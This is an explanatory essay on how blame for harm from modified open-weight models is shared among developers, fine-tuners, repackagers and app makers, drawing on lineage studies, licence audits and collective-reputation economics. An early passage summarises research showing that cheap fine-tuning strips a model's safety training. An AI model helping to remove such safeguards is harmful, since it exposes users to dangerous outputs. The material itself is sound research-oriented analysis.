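# Who is blamed when a modified open-weight AI model does harm, and what this does to the original developer's incentive to make it safe

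## What happens to a model after its weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek publish these models, and other people modify them and publish the results. When a modified version does harm, for example by coaching a fraudster or producing sexual images of a real person, people can blame the company that trained the original, whoever modified it, the website that hosts the file, or the maker of an app that uses it. Companies make their models safe partly to protect their reputations, so if the original developer receives little of the blame, it may lose much of its reason to build safeguards that survive modification.

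### Weights, training and modification

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen family, has 2.4 trillion of them, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). To set these numbers, the developer first runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights each time the prediction is wrong. A second stage of training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour, usually happens in this second stage. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, rather than in a separate safeguard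 around the file.

Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete working model that they can modify, but the weights alone don't let them rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

A base model is the published model that others build on. For questions of blame, it is useful to include models that the developer has already safety-trained, though some engineers reserve the term for the raw text predictor. A model made by changing a base model's weights is a derivative. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples so that it picks up their style or skill. An adapter does the same job with a small file of extra weights used alongside the originals.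 Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same internal layout, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper computer.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training as readily as it can add a skill. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews the experiments. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safeguards, so a fine-tuner can make a model less safe without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

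### From developer to user

Suppose a company called Northlake trains a language model called Heron. Northlake gives Heron safety training, tests it, and uploads the weights to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. It also publishes a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds people only if the licence or a contract makes it so. Northlake knows more about Heron than anyone else, including its training data, its test results and the weaknesses Northlake chose not to fix. After the first download, it can do very little with that knowledge. It can see how many times Heron has been downloaded, but not the conversations people have with it on their own machines.

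If Northlake had kept the weights and rented out access over the internet, it could have monitored use, limited its rate, investigated abuse, cut off abusers, updated the safeguards or withdrawn the model. Toh and Jain list these powers for a developer that hosts its own model. Northlake loses all of them over each copy that somebody downloads. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the model hub Hugging Face, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

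Mara, a fine-tuner, downloads Heron because she wants a model that writes better romantic fiction. She finds its refusals tiresome, so she fine-tunes it on a few thousand stories in which the assistant never declines, and uploads the result as Heron-Velvet. She can read her own training examples and try the model out, but she cannot see Northlake's data or internal tests, and she probably has neither the money nor the inclination to run her own safety tests. She decides what goes on the new model card, including whether to mention Heron.

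A repackager then quantizes Heron-Velvet so that it runs on a laptop. He wants to change only its size, and he may process dozens of models in a week without talking to any of them. Repackagers are little known but important. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, quoted by the technology analysts at Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, third among the sources of derivatives on the hub, behind Qwen and Google.

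An app maker finds the small version and uses it to build a companion app called Lull. The app maker has more control over what users experience than anyone else who handles the model after Northlake. It writes the model's standing instructions and can add a filter, check ages, read the conversations if its design allows, or switch to another model overnight. But it lacks knowledge of the model itself. The user sees a chat window and the name Lull. If Lull gives him dangerous medical advice, he won't see the names Heron, Mara or Northlake anywhere on the screen.

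Real chains can be longer than this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree, included as an illustration, starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. The other 128 models, most of the tree, descend from somebody else's derivative rather than directly from IBM's model.

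Only about two-thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, and the cards tend to get shorter over successive generations of models. This is one way the record of a model's lineage, the chain back to its base model, gets lost. Licences also tend to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes departing from the upstream terms. A use that Northlake forbade may therefore be missing from the terms that Lull's maker reads.

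Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, and over 200,000 companies are among its customers and visitors, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), by the chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed to buy it in September 2026. Not all of those models are derivatives, and nobody seems to have a settled count of the ones that are. Hugging Face's August report found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hub, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. Derivatives on other platforms might explain some of the gap, but Alibaba had already claimed 180,000 on Hugging Face alone ten months earlier, so the two companies must be counting different things. Neither total distinguishes a harmless quantization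 from a model like Heron-Velvet.

### The reputational argument

The case for trusting reputation to keep AI developers careful runs as follows.

1. A product misbehaves, and people hear about it.
2. They connect the harm with the company that made the product.
3. They think worse of the company, and some of them act on it. Customers leave, recruits go elsewhere, officials start asking questions.
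4. The company loses money, or something else that it values.
5. The company could have made the harm less likely, for less than it stood to lose.
6. Looking ahead, it therefore pays for safety.

This argument is reasonably convincing for a chatbot that a company runs under its own name, but less so for a derivative. The second step is weaker because Lull's user has never heard of Northlake. The third can fail because a journalist may trace Lull back to Heron and report it, but leave readers thinking Mara is at fault for removing the safeguards. The fifth is also weaker because if Mara can strip Heron's safety training for a couple of hundred dollars, more training of the same kind would not have prevented the harm. Northlake would have needed tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive later changes to the weights.

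To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a serious incident would do $100 million of reputational damage, and $2 million a year of safety work would cut the yearly chance of one by five percentage points. If Northlake runs Heron itself and bears the whole loss, the work saves it an expected $5 million a year and is worth doing. If the incident instead comes from a derivative and Northlake bears only a fifth of the loss (its blame share), the expected saving is $1 million a year, which is less than the work costs. If fine-tuners also remove the safeguard half the time, the saving falls to $500,000.

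Northlake will still want Heron to behave well as shipped, because it probably also offers the model through its own app or paid service, where its blame share is close to one. But it may not spend extra on safeguards that still work after someone like Mara has modified the weights.

### Blame, buyers and courts

The word "reputation" blurs some differences that affect the argument. Public blame is a moral judgement, expressed in headlines, hearings and boycotts. A buyer's belief about quality is closer to a forecast. A bank considering Heron for its customer service wants to know how Heron will behave when the bank uses it. The bank may learn almost nothing about that from the Lull story, because it will not be using Mara's weights. Legal liability is different again, because a court decides whether someone broke a duty and must pay, and it may give little weight to who looked worst in the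 press.

One incident can affect these differently. Newspapers might harshly criticize Northlake while the bank still signs up and a court holds only Lull's maker liable. Or the press might never mention Northlake, while engineers who follow such incidents conclude that Heron's safeguards are too easy to remove and choose another model for a children's product.

Business buyers are still making up their minds about open-weight models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) spoke to Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear, who was attracted by lower cost, faster responses and less risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC called open-weight models a top topic with clients but did not yet see them used at scale. Buyers' opinions may be easier to damage while they are still forming, though buyers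 could equally end up deciding on price.

### What developers gain from free weights

How much a damaged reputation hurts a developer depends on what it was getting in return for publishing the weights, which is mostly not payment for them.

The model card that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the open version of Qwen3.8-Max directs people who would rather not run such a large model themselves to the Qwen Cloud service. The official version there also accepts images and includes built-in tools, while the free weights handle only text. Rai explains that as more developers use the models, they build more derivatives, which attract new users, while Alibaba's cloud platform brings Qwen to business customers in markets such as Southeast Asia and Africa.

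*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report, gives Alibaba's results for the quarter to September 2026. Revenue from cloud and computing services rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, with an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion. The division that holds the model labs and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba's own announcement for the previous quarter shows that the cloud division made 5.6 billion and the labs and apps lost 13.9 billion. Alibaba loses money in the division that makes the models and hopes to earn it back through its cloud business. These figures cannot show how much of the cloud business comes from free weights, since many cloud customers only rent computers, and part of the labs' loss is the cost of running the Qwen app. But they suggest that a damaged Qwen name would hurt Alibaba among businesses choosing a cloud supplier. Those buyers are likely to care more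 about how the model behaves for them than about what someone else's modified version did.

Meta sells advertising, and its reasons for publishing weights are less direct. 李 (2026), in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*, a Chinese commentary that draws on an InfoWorld article, traces them to Mark Zuckerberg's wish not to depend on another company's platform in AI as Meta depended on Apple's in mobile phones. If enough people build on Llama, chipmakers and toolmakers will design for it, and Meta benefits without risking its main income. Zuckerberg's own statements are mostly about adoption. That January, he said he thought 2025 could be the year when Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used AI models (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives on Hugging Face as Llama, so on that measure the plan had not worked. A scandal over a Llama derivative would be unlikely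 to affect advertising sales much, but Meta could lose goodwill among developers and legislators, which is harder to measure.

According to 李, DeepSeek uses a very permissive licence to attract developers and build its brand, so it has a lot to lose if its reputation suffers. Nvidia, 李 adds, gains when models are cheap because people who run more models buy more chips. They would presumably keep buying chips after an incident with one of Nvidia's own models. Publishing weights could in principle also help a company recruit, because engineers who have spent years fine-tuning its models already know its work and may think of it first when they look for a job.

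Some developers also try to keep their names attached to what others build with their models. One Qwen licence requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, even if the product uses a derivative. The rule exempts small apps such as Lull, which has a few thousand users, although their operators may be more likely to be careless. In November 2025 Alibaba cited the 180,000 derivatives of its models on Hugging Face as evidence of its undisputed leadership in open-source AI. A company that advertises derivatives to investors will find it a little harder to deny any connection to one that does harm.

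Rai notes that download and derivative counts have also become one measure of national influence in the AI race between the United States and China. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. In their July letter, Meta, Nvidia and the other signatories base their case on American leadership. They had commercial reasons too, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. For a Chinese developer, the most expensive consequence of a bad reputation abroad might therefore be the loss of a whole market, even if its customers there had no complaints.

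## Can a misbehaving model be traced to the one it was built from?

Nobody can blame Northlake for Lull's bad medical advice until somebody works out that Lull runs on a descendant of Heron. Whether they can depends largely on what they have access to. A derivative's page on the model hub often names its parent, and a programmer with access to Lull's code could see which model it loads, but a user sees only the chat window. Most of the research concerns the hub because its records are public, even though the harm to users happens in the app.

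### Records on the model hub

Anyone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name its base model in a field on the model card, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that 29.6% of the site's 1.92 million models named a base model in August 2025. The other 70% must include original models, abandoned experiments and derivatives whose makers didn't name a base model, but nobody seems to know the proportions.

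*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what survives from one generation of models to the next. It tracks restrictions on use, such as bans on surveillance or malware, across 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold a model's files and its card) as they stood in October 2025. Xu, Ye and colleagues used the repositories' names and the cards' fields and text to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. They compared their links with a language model's reading of the same pages for a sample of 417 repositories, and the match scored 94% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links.

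The researchers began with 1,916 models that were at the top of their family trees and had licences restricting use. They found 133,812 descendants within ten steps of these models. Each step is one modification, so Heron-Velvet is one step from Heron and the laptop version is two. A program then classified every licence as restrictive, permissive or unknown.

Xu and colleagues called a descendant auditable if the public documents were enough to tell which kind of terms applied to it. A model failed if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognisable. It also failed if it was merged from models with conflicting terms and there was too little evidence to reconcile them. A model that openly contradicted its parent's restrictions still passed, because an auditor could see the contradiction.

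The share of descendants whose licences still showed restrictions on use halved every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, that rate leaves about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. The auditable share, which also includes models with clearly permissive terms, fell less smoothly. It was 38% after one step, rose above 50% at times between the second and fourth, then dropped to 26% after six and 9% after seven. The early dip might come from hasty uploads that nobody builds on, though Xu and colleagues don't test this.

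The paper puts the "governance horizon", the depth at which no more than a fifth of models remain auditable, at seven steps. With a threshold of two-fifths, the horizon would have been a single step. The result for the first step is probably more important, since most derivatives are in the first few generations.

These figures don't measure whether people know which base model a derivative came from. If Mara uploads Heron-Velvet with no licence, it counts as unauditable, even though its name and card may make its parent obvious. Xu and colleagues could include a descendant only if public records connected it to its ancestors, so their figures describe models whose lineage is known but whose licence terms are missing. They leave out derivatives with no recorded parent, which are the ones that would let Northlake escape notice.

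The study also compares models with software packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive each package's licence was, starting from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to stay open. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. They calculated a half-life of 6.74 steps, far higher than the 1.31 for models, but the two figures measure different things, and the curve behind the 6.74 explains only 13% of the variation in the data. The levelling off is better evidence than the half-life. A Python package has to name the packages it depends on in a form that an installer can read, whereas a fine-tuned model already contains everything it took from its parent and runs just as well if nobody records where it came from.

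Xu and colleagues simulated some remedies. When the hub copied a parent's terms to children that lacked them, the horizon didn't move until the hub had filled more than half of the gaps, and deep generations became reliably auditable only when it had filled nearly all of them. Many families have no recognisable licence anywhere upstream, so there is nothing to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the average horizon rose from seven steps to almost twenty, although individual simulations ranged from eight to more than thirty.

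Other studies measure this gradual loss between a parent model and its child. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Google's Gemma licence, for example, banned sexually explicit uses, including sexual chatbots, and required anyone who passed on a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative's licence differed from Gemma's, it was most often Apache or MIT, which have no such ban. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), Han, Shi and colleagues checked 908,449 models and found that 56.67% of adapters omitted a licence. They put licence drift among fine-tunes at 8.05%, which is lower than Laufer and colleagues' figure, but that figure counted changes of any kind across a larger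 set of models.

### From the model to the app

The record of a model's origin gets much worse when the model becomes part of an application. Jewitt and colleagues studied open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, counting only models that came with both a full licence text and a copyright notice. Of the 2,104 cases in which an application used such a model, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's copyright notice.

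An application passed this narrow test only if it contained the exact wording of the notice, apart from punctuation and capital letters, so one that just said "powered by Heron" on its front page would have failed. Jewitt and colleagues found the applications by searching their code for the model's full name, so a programmer could still read the code of all 1,983 that failed and see which model each used. That would not help anyone investigate Lull, whose code is private.

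Original developers are partly responsible for the missing notices, because an app maker can't preserve a notice that the developer never wrote. Only 132 of the 4,077 permissively licensed models in the audit included both documents. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations, including Meta and Google, and only seven complied.

An earlier audit by the same team, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Applications kept AI-specific licences, which often restrict use, in 0.4% of cases. App makers can license their own code as they like, but AI-specific licences commonly require them to include the model's terms too.

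### Licences that require a name

A developer can try to keep its name on derivatives by requiring this in the licence. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must also display "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. If Northlake copied these terms, Mara could still call her model Heron-Velvet but not plain Velvet. Lull's maker would have to credit Heron, but could do so on an about page that many users would never see.

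Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, took a different approach by releasing its model Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added clause, which the blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* reproduces. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface, even if they run on a derivative of the model. Users are more likely to notice this kind of credit, but only very successful products have to give it.

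The ordinary MIT and Apache licences require much less. Someone who passes on the model has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it gives no permission to use the developer's trademarks except to say where the work came from. Lull's maker could satisfy either licence with a text file that no user opens.

Naming rules give a developer free advertising, but they also make it easier for a reporter to trace a model back to that developer after an incident. A developer that mostly worried about blame might reasonably prefer the Apache licence. Developers may not be able to enforce a naming rule anyway, because these licences rest largely on copyright, and no court has settled whether copyright covers model weights, as Chae, Kim and colleagues note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance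 of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

### Acceptable use policies

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all the models had a card, and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. That figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba published their usage policy on its own website and did not mention it in the cards or licences. Including them would roughly double the share, but a fine-tuner who reads only the card would not learn that the policy exists.

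The number of safety-related terms on a model's card had almost no relationship with its downloads and depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google tended to write more about safety, and Alibaba less. If buyers rewarded careful documentation, one might expect the most-downloaded models to be better documented.

Even a policy that people have read can be hard to enforce. It binds them only if they agree to it or a court treats them as having agreed, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms shown only through a link. Enforcement is harder still under the Apache licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use and change the work and sets out a complete list of conditions for passing it on, leaving no room for a separate ban on particular uses. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override such a ban. A policy inside the licence itself, as with Llama, has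 a firmer legal basis.

The developer also has to discover the breach. Northlake can't see Lull's conversations, so it would probably learn about them from the news. An acceptable use policy might still help Northlake then, because the company could tell reporters that it had prohibited this use.

### Inferring lineage from the model itself

When the records are missing, researchers can look for traces of the parent in the model. If they have both models' weights, they can compare them directly, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes most of them only slightly. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) describes an existing method, MoTHer, that connects the models with the most similar weights, then uses the statistical spread of each model's weights to judge which came first. Researchers can't use MoTHer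 on Lull if the app maker keeps the weights on its own server.

Other methods need only the model's answers, so investigators can apply them to closed products. In *LLM DNA* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues put 600 questions from six standard tests to each of 305 models. They turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compressed each model's answers into one short numerical fingerprint. Models with similar fingerprints are likely to be related, and the method found relationships that nobody had documented. But similar fingerprints wouldn't show whether Heron-Velvet was built from Heron or the other way round.

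Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover the direction too. Their method requires a model that reports how probable it finds each word of a given text. Fine-tuning on a set of romantic stories makes a model find those stories more probable, and any later model built from it tends to inherit the change. For a possible parent f, a possible child m and a set of n examples, the method calculates

δ(f → m) = (1/n) Σ [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

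where S is the average log-probability that a model gives to the words of answer y after prompt x. If f really is the parent, δ should be large for the one task that m learned last and close to zero for every other task. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should stand out. If f is actually the child, the sign flips. The method scores every possible pair this way and picks the family tree with the highest total.

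Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees of models they had built from three base models and seven tasks. It identified the right parent 74% of the time, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had the training examples, knew which model each tree started from, had every model in the tree available and excluded merged models.

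A journalist investigating Lull would have few of these advantages but would also have less to prove. Connecting the app with Northlake only requires showing that its model belongs to the Heron family, not identifying the exact parent among Heron's many descendants. The most serious mistake would be to accuse the wrong developer, and success at sorting relatives within one known family is little evidence of how often that would happen.

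Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, makes lineage even harder to establish. The new model can pick up behaviors from the other without using any of its weights. Han and colleagues describe finding such connections as an open research question.

### Composer and Tenet

The best-known recent discovery of a hidden base model needed none of these methods. Cursor, a coding company, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. A developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through his own computer and within hours found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". His post got 2.6 million views, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. The *Composer 2 Technical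 Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

Fynn was lucky, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again. He was also one of many technically skilled customers who cared what they were paying for. A companion app with a few thousand users is unlikely to attract the same attention, at least until something goes wrong.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent because investors valued it as an AI research company and because a Chinese base model was awkward while US-China relations were tense. Both reasons apply when a product is doing well, but after a scandal, a company in Cursor's position might be eager to say whose model it had started with.

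Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model hosting company. VentureBeat thought Cursor might initially have broken the naming rule in Kimi's licence, but Moonshot did not complain about this in its reply. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was training new models from scratch by the time of Composer 2.5, so Moonshot may not get the credit for much longer.

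Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, did the opposite and named Kimi K3 as the base when it announced its legal model Tenet in August 2026. This helped Harvey promote Tenet, because it could show that the model completed almost twice as many of Harvey's test tasks as the unmodified Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* also drew attention to the connection, calling the choice of base "the detail worth stopping on". Moonshot AI promotes Tenet on its website as an example of what people can do with K3.

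If Tenet invented a court case, reporters would know at once that Moonshot had trained its base model, K3, but they would still have trouble deciding whose fault the error was. Harvey and Fireworks trained Tenet for two months on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, and the error could have come from that training or from K3. Harvey has also trained two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, as specialised tools that its main model can call on. A single piece of bad legal advice could therefore involve models from three original developers, and a law firm might be unable to tell which one caused the problem, even though all three are publicly named.

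## What does the economics of shared reputation predict?

A law firm that gets a bad answer from Tenet, and can't tell whether Harvey or Moonshot caused it, may trust both a little less. Economists studied this behavior long before it applied to AI models. A collective reputation is one that several producers share because buyers cannot fully tell them apart. French wine, Swiss watches and German cars each have one.

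Much of the theory predicts that producers take less care of a reputation they share than of one that is theirs alone. Some of it predicts the opposite, and the prediction can depend on details such as whether buyers mostly hear good news or bad.

### Judging a member by its group

Later papers treat *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published in a journal in 1996) as the first formal model of shared reputation. It assumes that buyers have partial information about each seller's past, because sellers would have no reason to protect the group's name if buyers knew nothing about individuals, and buyers could ignore the group if they knew everything.

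In each period, every seller meets a new buyer, who either trusts the seller with a valuable job or offers a lesser one in which cheating would do less damage. Some sellers never cheat and some always do. The rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, cheat when it pays. Each new buyer has a probability x of discovering that a seller has cheated before. In the simplest version, where further cheating doesn't make discovery any more likely, an opportunist stays honest if

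G < x · δ · (B − b)

where G is the gain from cheating, B − b is how much more the valuable job is worth to the seller than the lesser one, and δ is the weight the seller puts on the next period, allowing for the chance of having left the market by then.

In an invented example, if cheating gains a seller 10, the valuable job is worth an extra 40, x is 30% and δ is 0.85, then the right-hand side is 10.2, so the seller does slightly better by staying honest. This holds only while buyers trust sellers with clean records. If buyers distrust everyone, a clean record brings no benefit, so opportunists cheat and the distrust is justified.

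How well a clean record predicts honesty therefore depends on how opportunists behave. Suppose that 40% of sellers are always honest, 10% always cheat, 50% are opportunists, and a tenth of all sellers are replaced by newcomers each period. A seller with no known offences will deal honestly about 92% of the time if opportunists behave, but 48% of the time if they cheat. If buyers trust only sellers who are at least 70% likely to deal honestly, either situation can last indefinitely.

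Tirole then considers a single period in which cheating is so profitable that every opportunist does it. They keep cheating afterwards because their records are already spoiled. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers can't tell them from old cheats who haven't been caught. With the figures above, buyers would distrust clean records for at least five periods even if every newcomer behaved perfectly. A newcomer could gain about 37 by cheating during that time, and would lose at most 35.5 from the distrust that followed. So the newcomers cheat too, as does the next generation, and the market never recovers. A brief crackdown may not help, because it would end before trust returned.

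If businesses came to think of Heron derivatives as unsafe, a new fine-tuner might likewise gain nothing from being careful and stop trying. The damage probably wouldn't be permanent, though. Tirole's result requires that buyers don't know how long a seller has been in business, whereas a model hub shows when each model was uploaded. If Northlake released a much safer Heron 2, buyers could judge its derivatives separately from the earlier ones.

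Tirole also considers a car factory. A car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car and can judge only the brand, so the manufacturer keeps its workers careful by firing those who do bad work. Northlake can't discipline Mara this way because she isn't its employee.

### Free-riding

Suppose ten vineyards share a regional name, and one of them could spend $20,000 on better grapes that would raise the region's sales by $100,000. If the ten share the gain equally, that vineyard gets $10,000 and loses $10,000 overall, so it would do better to save its money and hope the other nine invest. With a hundred vineyards, its share would be only $1,000. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) traces this line of work to Winfree and McCluskey (2005) and Fleckinger (2007), who studied how a producer's weight in the group affects its incentive to free-ride.

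Fine-tuners are in a worse position than the vineyards, because there are so many Qwen derivatives that someone who carefully tests one can expect almost no benefit from improving Qwen's reputation.

But sharing a reputation can make producers try harder. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) compares two firms that sell under separate brands with two that share one. Each firm is either competent or incompetent, and only competent firms can invest in quality. Buyers remember the last two results, but under a shared brand they don't know which firm produced each one.

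A firm with its own brand can become complacent once buyers are nearly sure it is competent, because another good product adds little to its reputation. It can also become discouraged if buyers are nearly sure it is incompetent, because one success won't change their minds. A shared brand makes buyers less likely to become that sure either way, since the other firm might be responsible for a very good or very bad record.

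Neeman and colleagues find two situations in which this effect can outweigh free-riding. When a faulty product is strong evidence of incompetence, as in routine manufacturing, sharing a brand helps if its reputation starts low. When a good product is strong evidence of competence, because few firms have the know-how to make it, sharing a brand helps if its reputation starts high. In both cases the firms must not care too much about the future, because the more they care, the more they are tempted to rely on each other's later efforts.

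An AI safety failure seems closer to a manufacturing fault, so the shared name would have to start with a low reputation. That might be the case for an obscure developer that foreign buyers know only as one of the Chinese open-model companies. The developer might give up on safety if its own name were ruined, but it would still have something to gain under the wider label.

The argument of Fleckinger and colleagues is stranger, because in their model the free-riders themselves make other producers work harder. Each producer has its own cost θ of making a good product, somewhere between 0 and 1. A good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. Reviewers recognise a good product with probability e, and everything they don't recognise sells at a price μ that reflects the group's reputation. A producer therefore makes a good product if

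θ ≤ e(1 − μ)

because recognition raises the price from μ to 1. The better the group's reputation, the less a producer gains from recognition. High-cost producers free-ride and drag μ down, which gives low-cost producers more reason to stand out.

If costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and reviewers recognise half of all good products, these formulas imply that 38% of products are good under a shared reputation, compared with 31% if buyers could judge each producer separately.

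The results above assume that buyers learn only about good products. That may be true of wine reviews, but scandals reveal bad products. In an appendix, Fleckinger and colleagues consider the case where only bad products come to light. The condition becomes θ ≤ eμ, and a producer now has more reason to be careful when the group's reputation is good, because it has more to lose. With the same evenly spread costs and a 50% detection rate, no producer makes a good product under a shared reputation. With separate reputations, as many as half of the products can be good, but there can also be no good products if buyers expect bad ones.

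News about AI safety is mostly bad, because newspapers don't report when a companion app gives sensible medical advice. The encouraging result is therefore unlikely to apply to Heron unless somebody starts publishing tests that show which derivatives are safe.

Fleckinger and colleagues also find that, in the good-news version, groups tend to break up because the most efficient producers would rather be judged alone. Similarly, a fine-tuner who had tested her model thoroughly might leave "Heron" out of its name, and people would then judge Heron by the models of careless fine-tuners.

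### What Volkswagen's scandal cost other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. Nobody was accusing those companies of cheating at the time, and a BMW had passed the tests that led investigators to Volkswagen. But German carmakers had advertised "German engineering" for years, so they shared a reputation that Volkswagen could damage.

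The damage to other German carmakers is hard to measure because someone who no longer wants a Volkswagen may buy a BMW instead. Bachmann and colleagues first compared growth in monthly US sales for the three uninvolved German makes with growth for non-German makes, from January 2011 to August 2016. After the scandal, the German makes' growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. Excluding diesel vehicles, the fall was 8.4 points, so a general dislike of diesel can't explain most of it.

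The researchers then built a statistical model of how American households choose cars. It used data on sales, prices and features, along with surveys in which buyers named the other car they had most seriously considered. These second choices indicate where Volkswagen's customers would go if they left, so the researchers could separate the effect of lost reputation from the effect of customers switching between brands.

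They estimated that buyers' valuation of a car fell by an average of $3,057 for the Volkswagen group and $2,057 for the other German makers. In their simulation of the 2014 market with prices unchanged, the lost reputation alone cut the other German makers' annual sales by 34.6%, or about 245,000 vehicles. Customers leaving Volkswagen offset 11.0 percentage points of that loss, so the scandal reduced the other makers' sales by a net 23.5%, worth $7.7 billion in revenue.

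These percentages come from a simulation and are much larger than the 9.2-point difference in actual sales growth. The estimate behind the $2,057 is also imprecise. In the main version it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, although it reaches 5% when the researchers summarise the cars' features differently. The evidence that the scandal hurt the other German makers is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much it hurt them.

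Bachmann and colleagues think it unlikely that buyers simply suspected BMW of cheating too. In the two weeks after the news, the positive share of tweets about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points, from its usual level of about 12%, but the negative share hardly changed. Google searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed within their normal range while searches for Volkswagen soared. This is reasonable evidence, though people can suspect a company without looking it up.

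The researchers conclude that companies may spend too little on a reputation when other companies share the benefits. The closest parallel in AI is that a scandal over Lull could hurt other apps built on Heron, or other open models from Northlake's country. The study is less informative about Northlake itself, because Northlake made the model that Lull is built on, whereas BMW hadn't made the engines in Volkswagen's cars.

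It also suggests that downloads can be a misleading measure of whether an AI incident has hurt a developer. If Lull's users moved to another companion app that also ran on a Heron derivative, Heron's downloads might hold steady even though people trusted it less.

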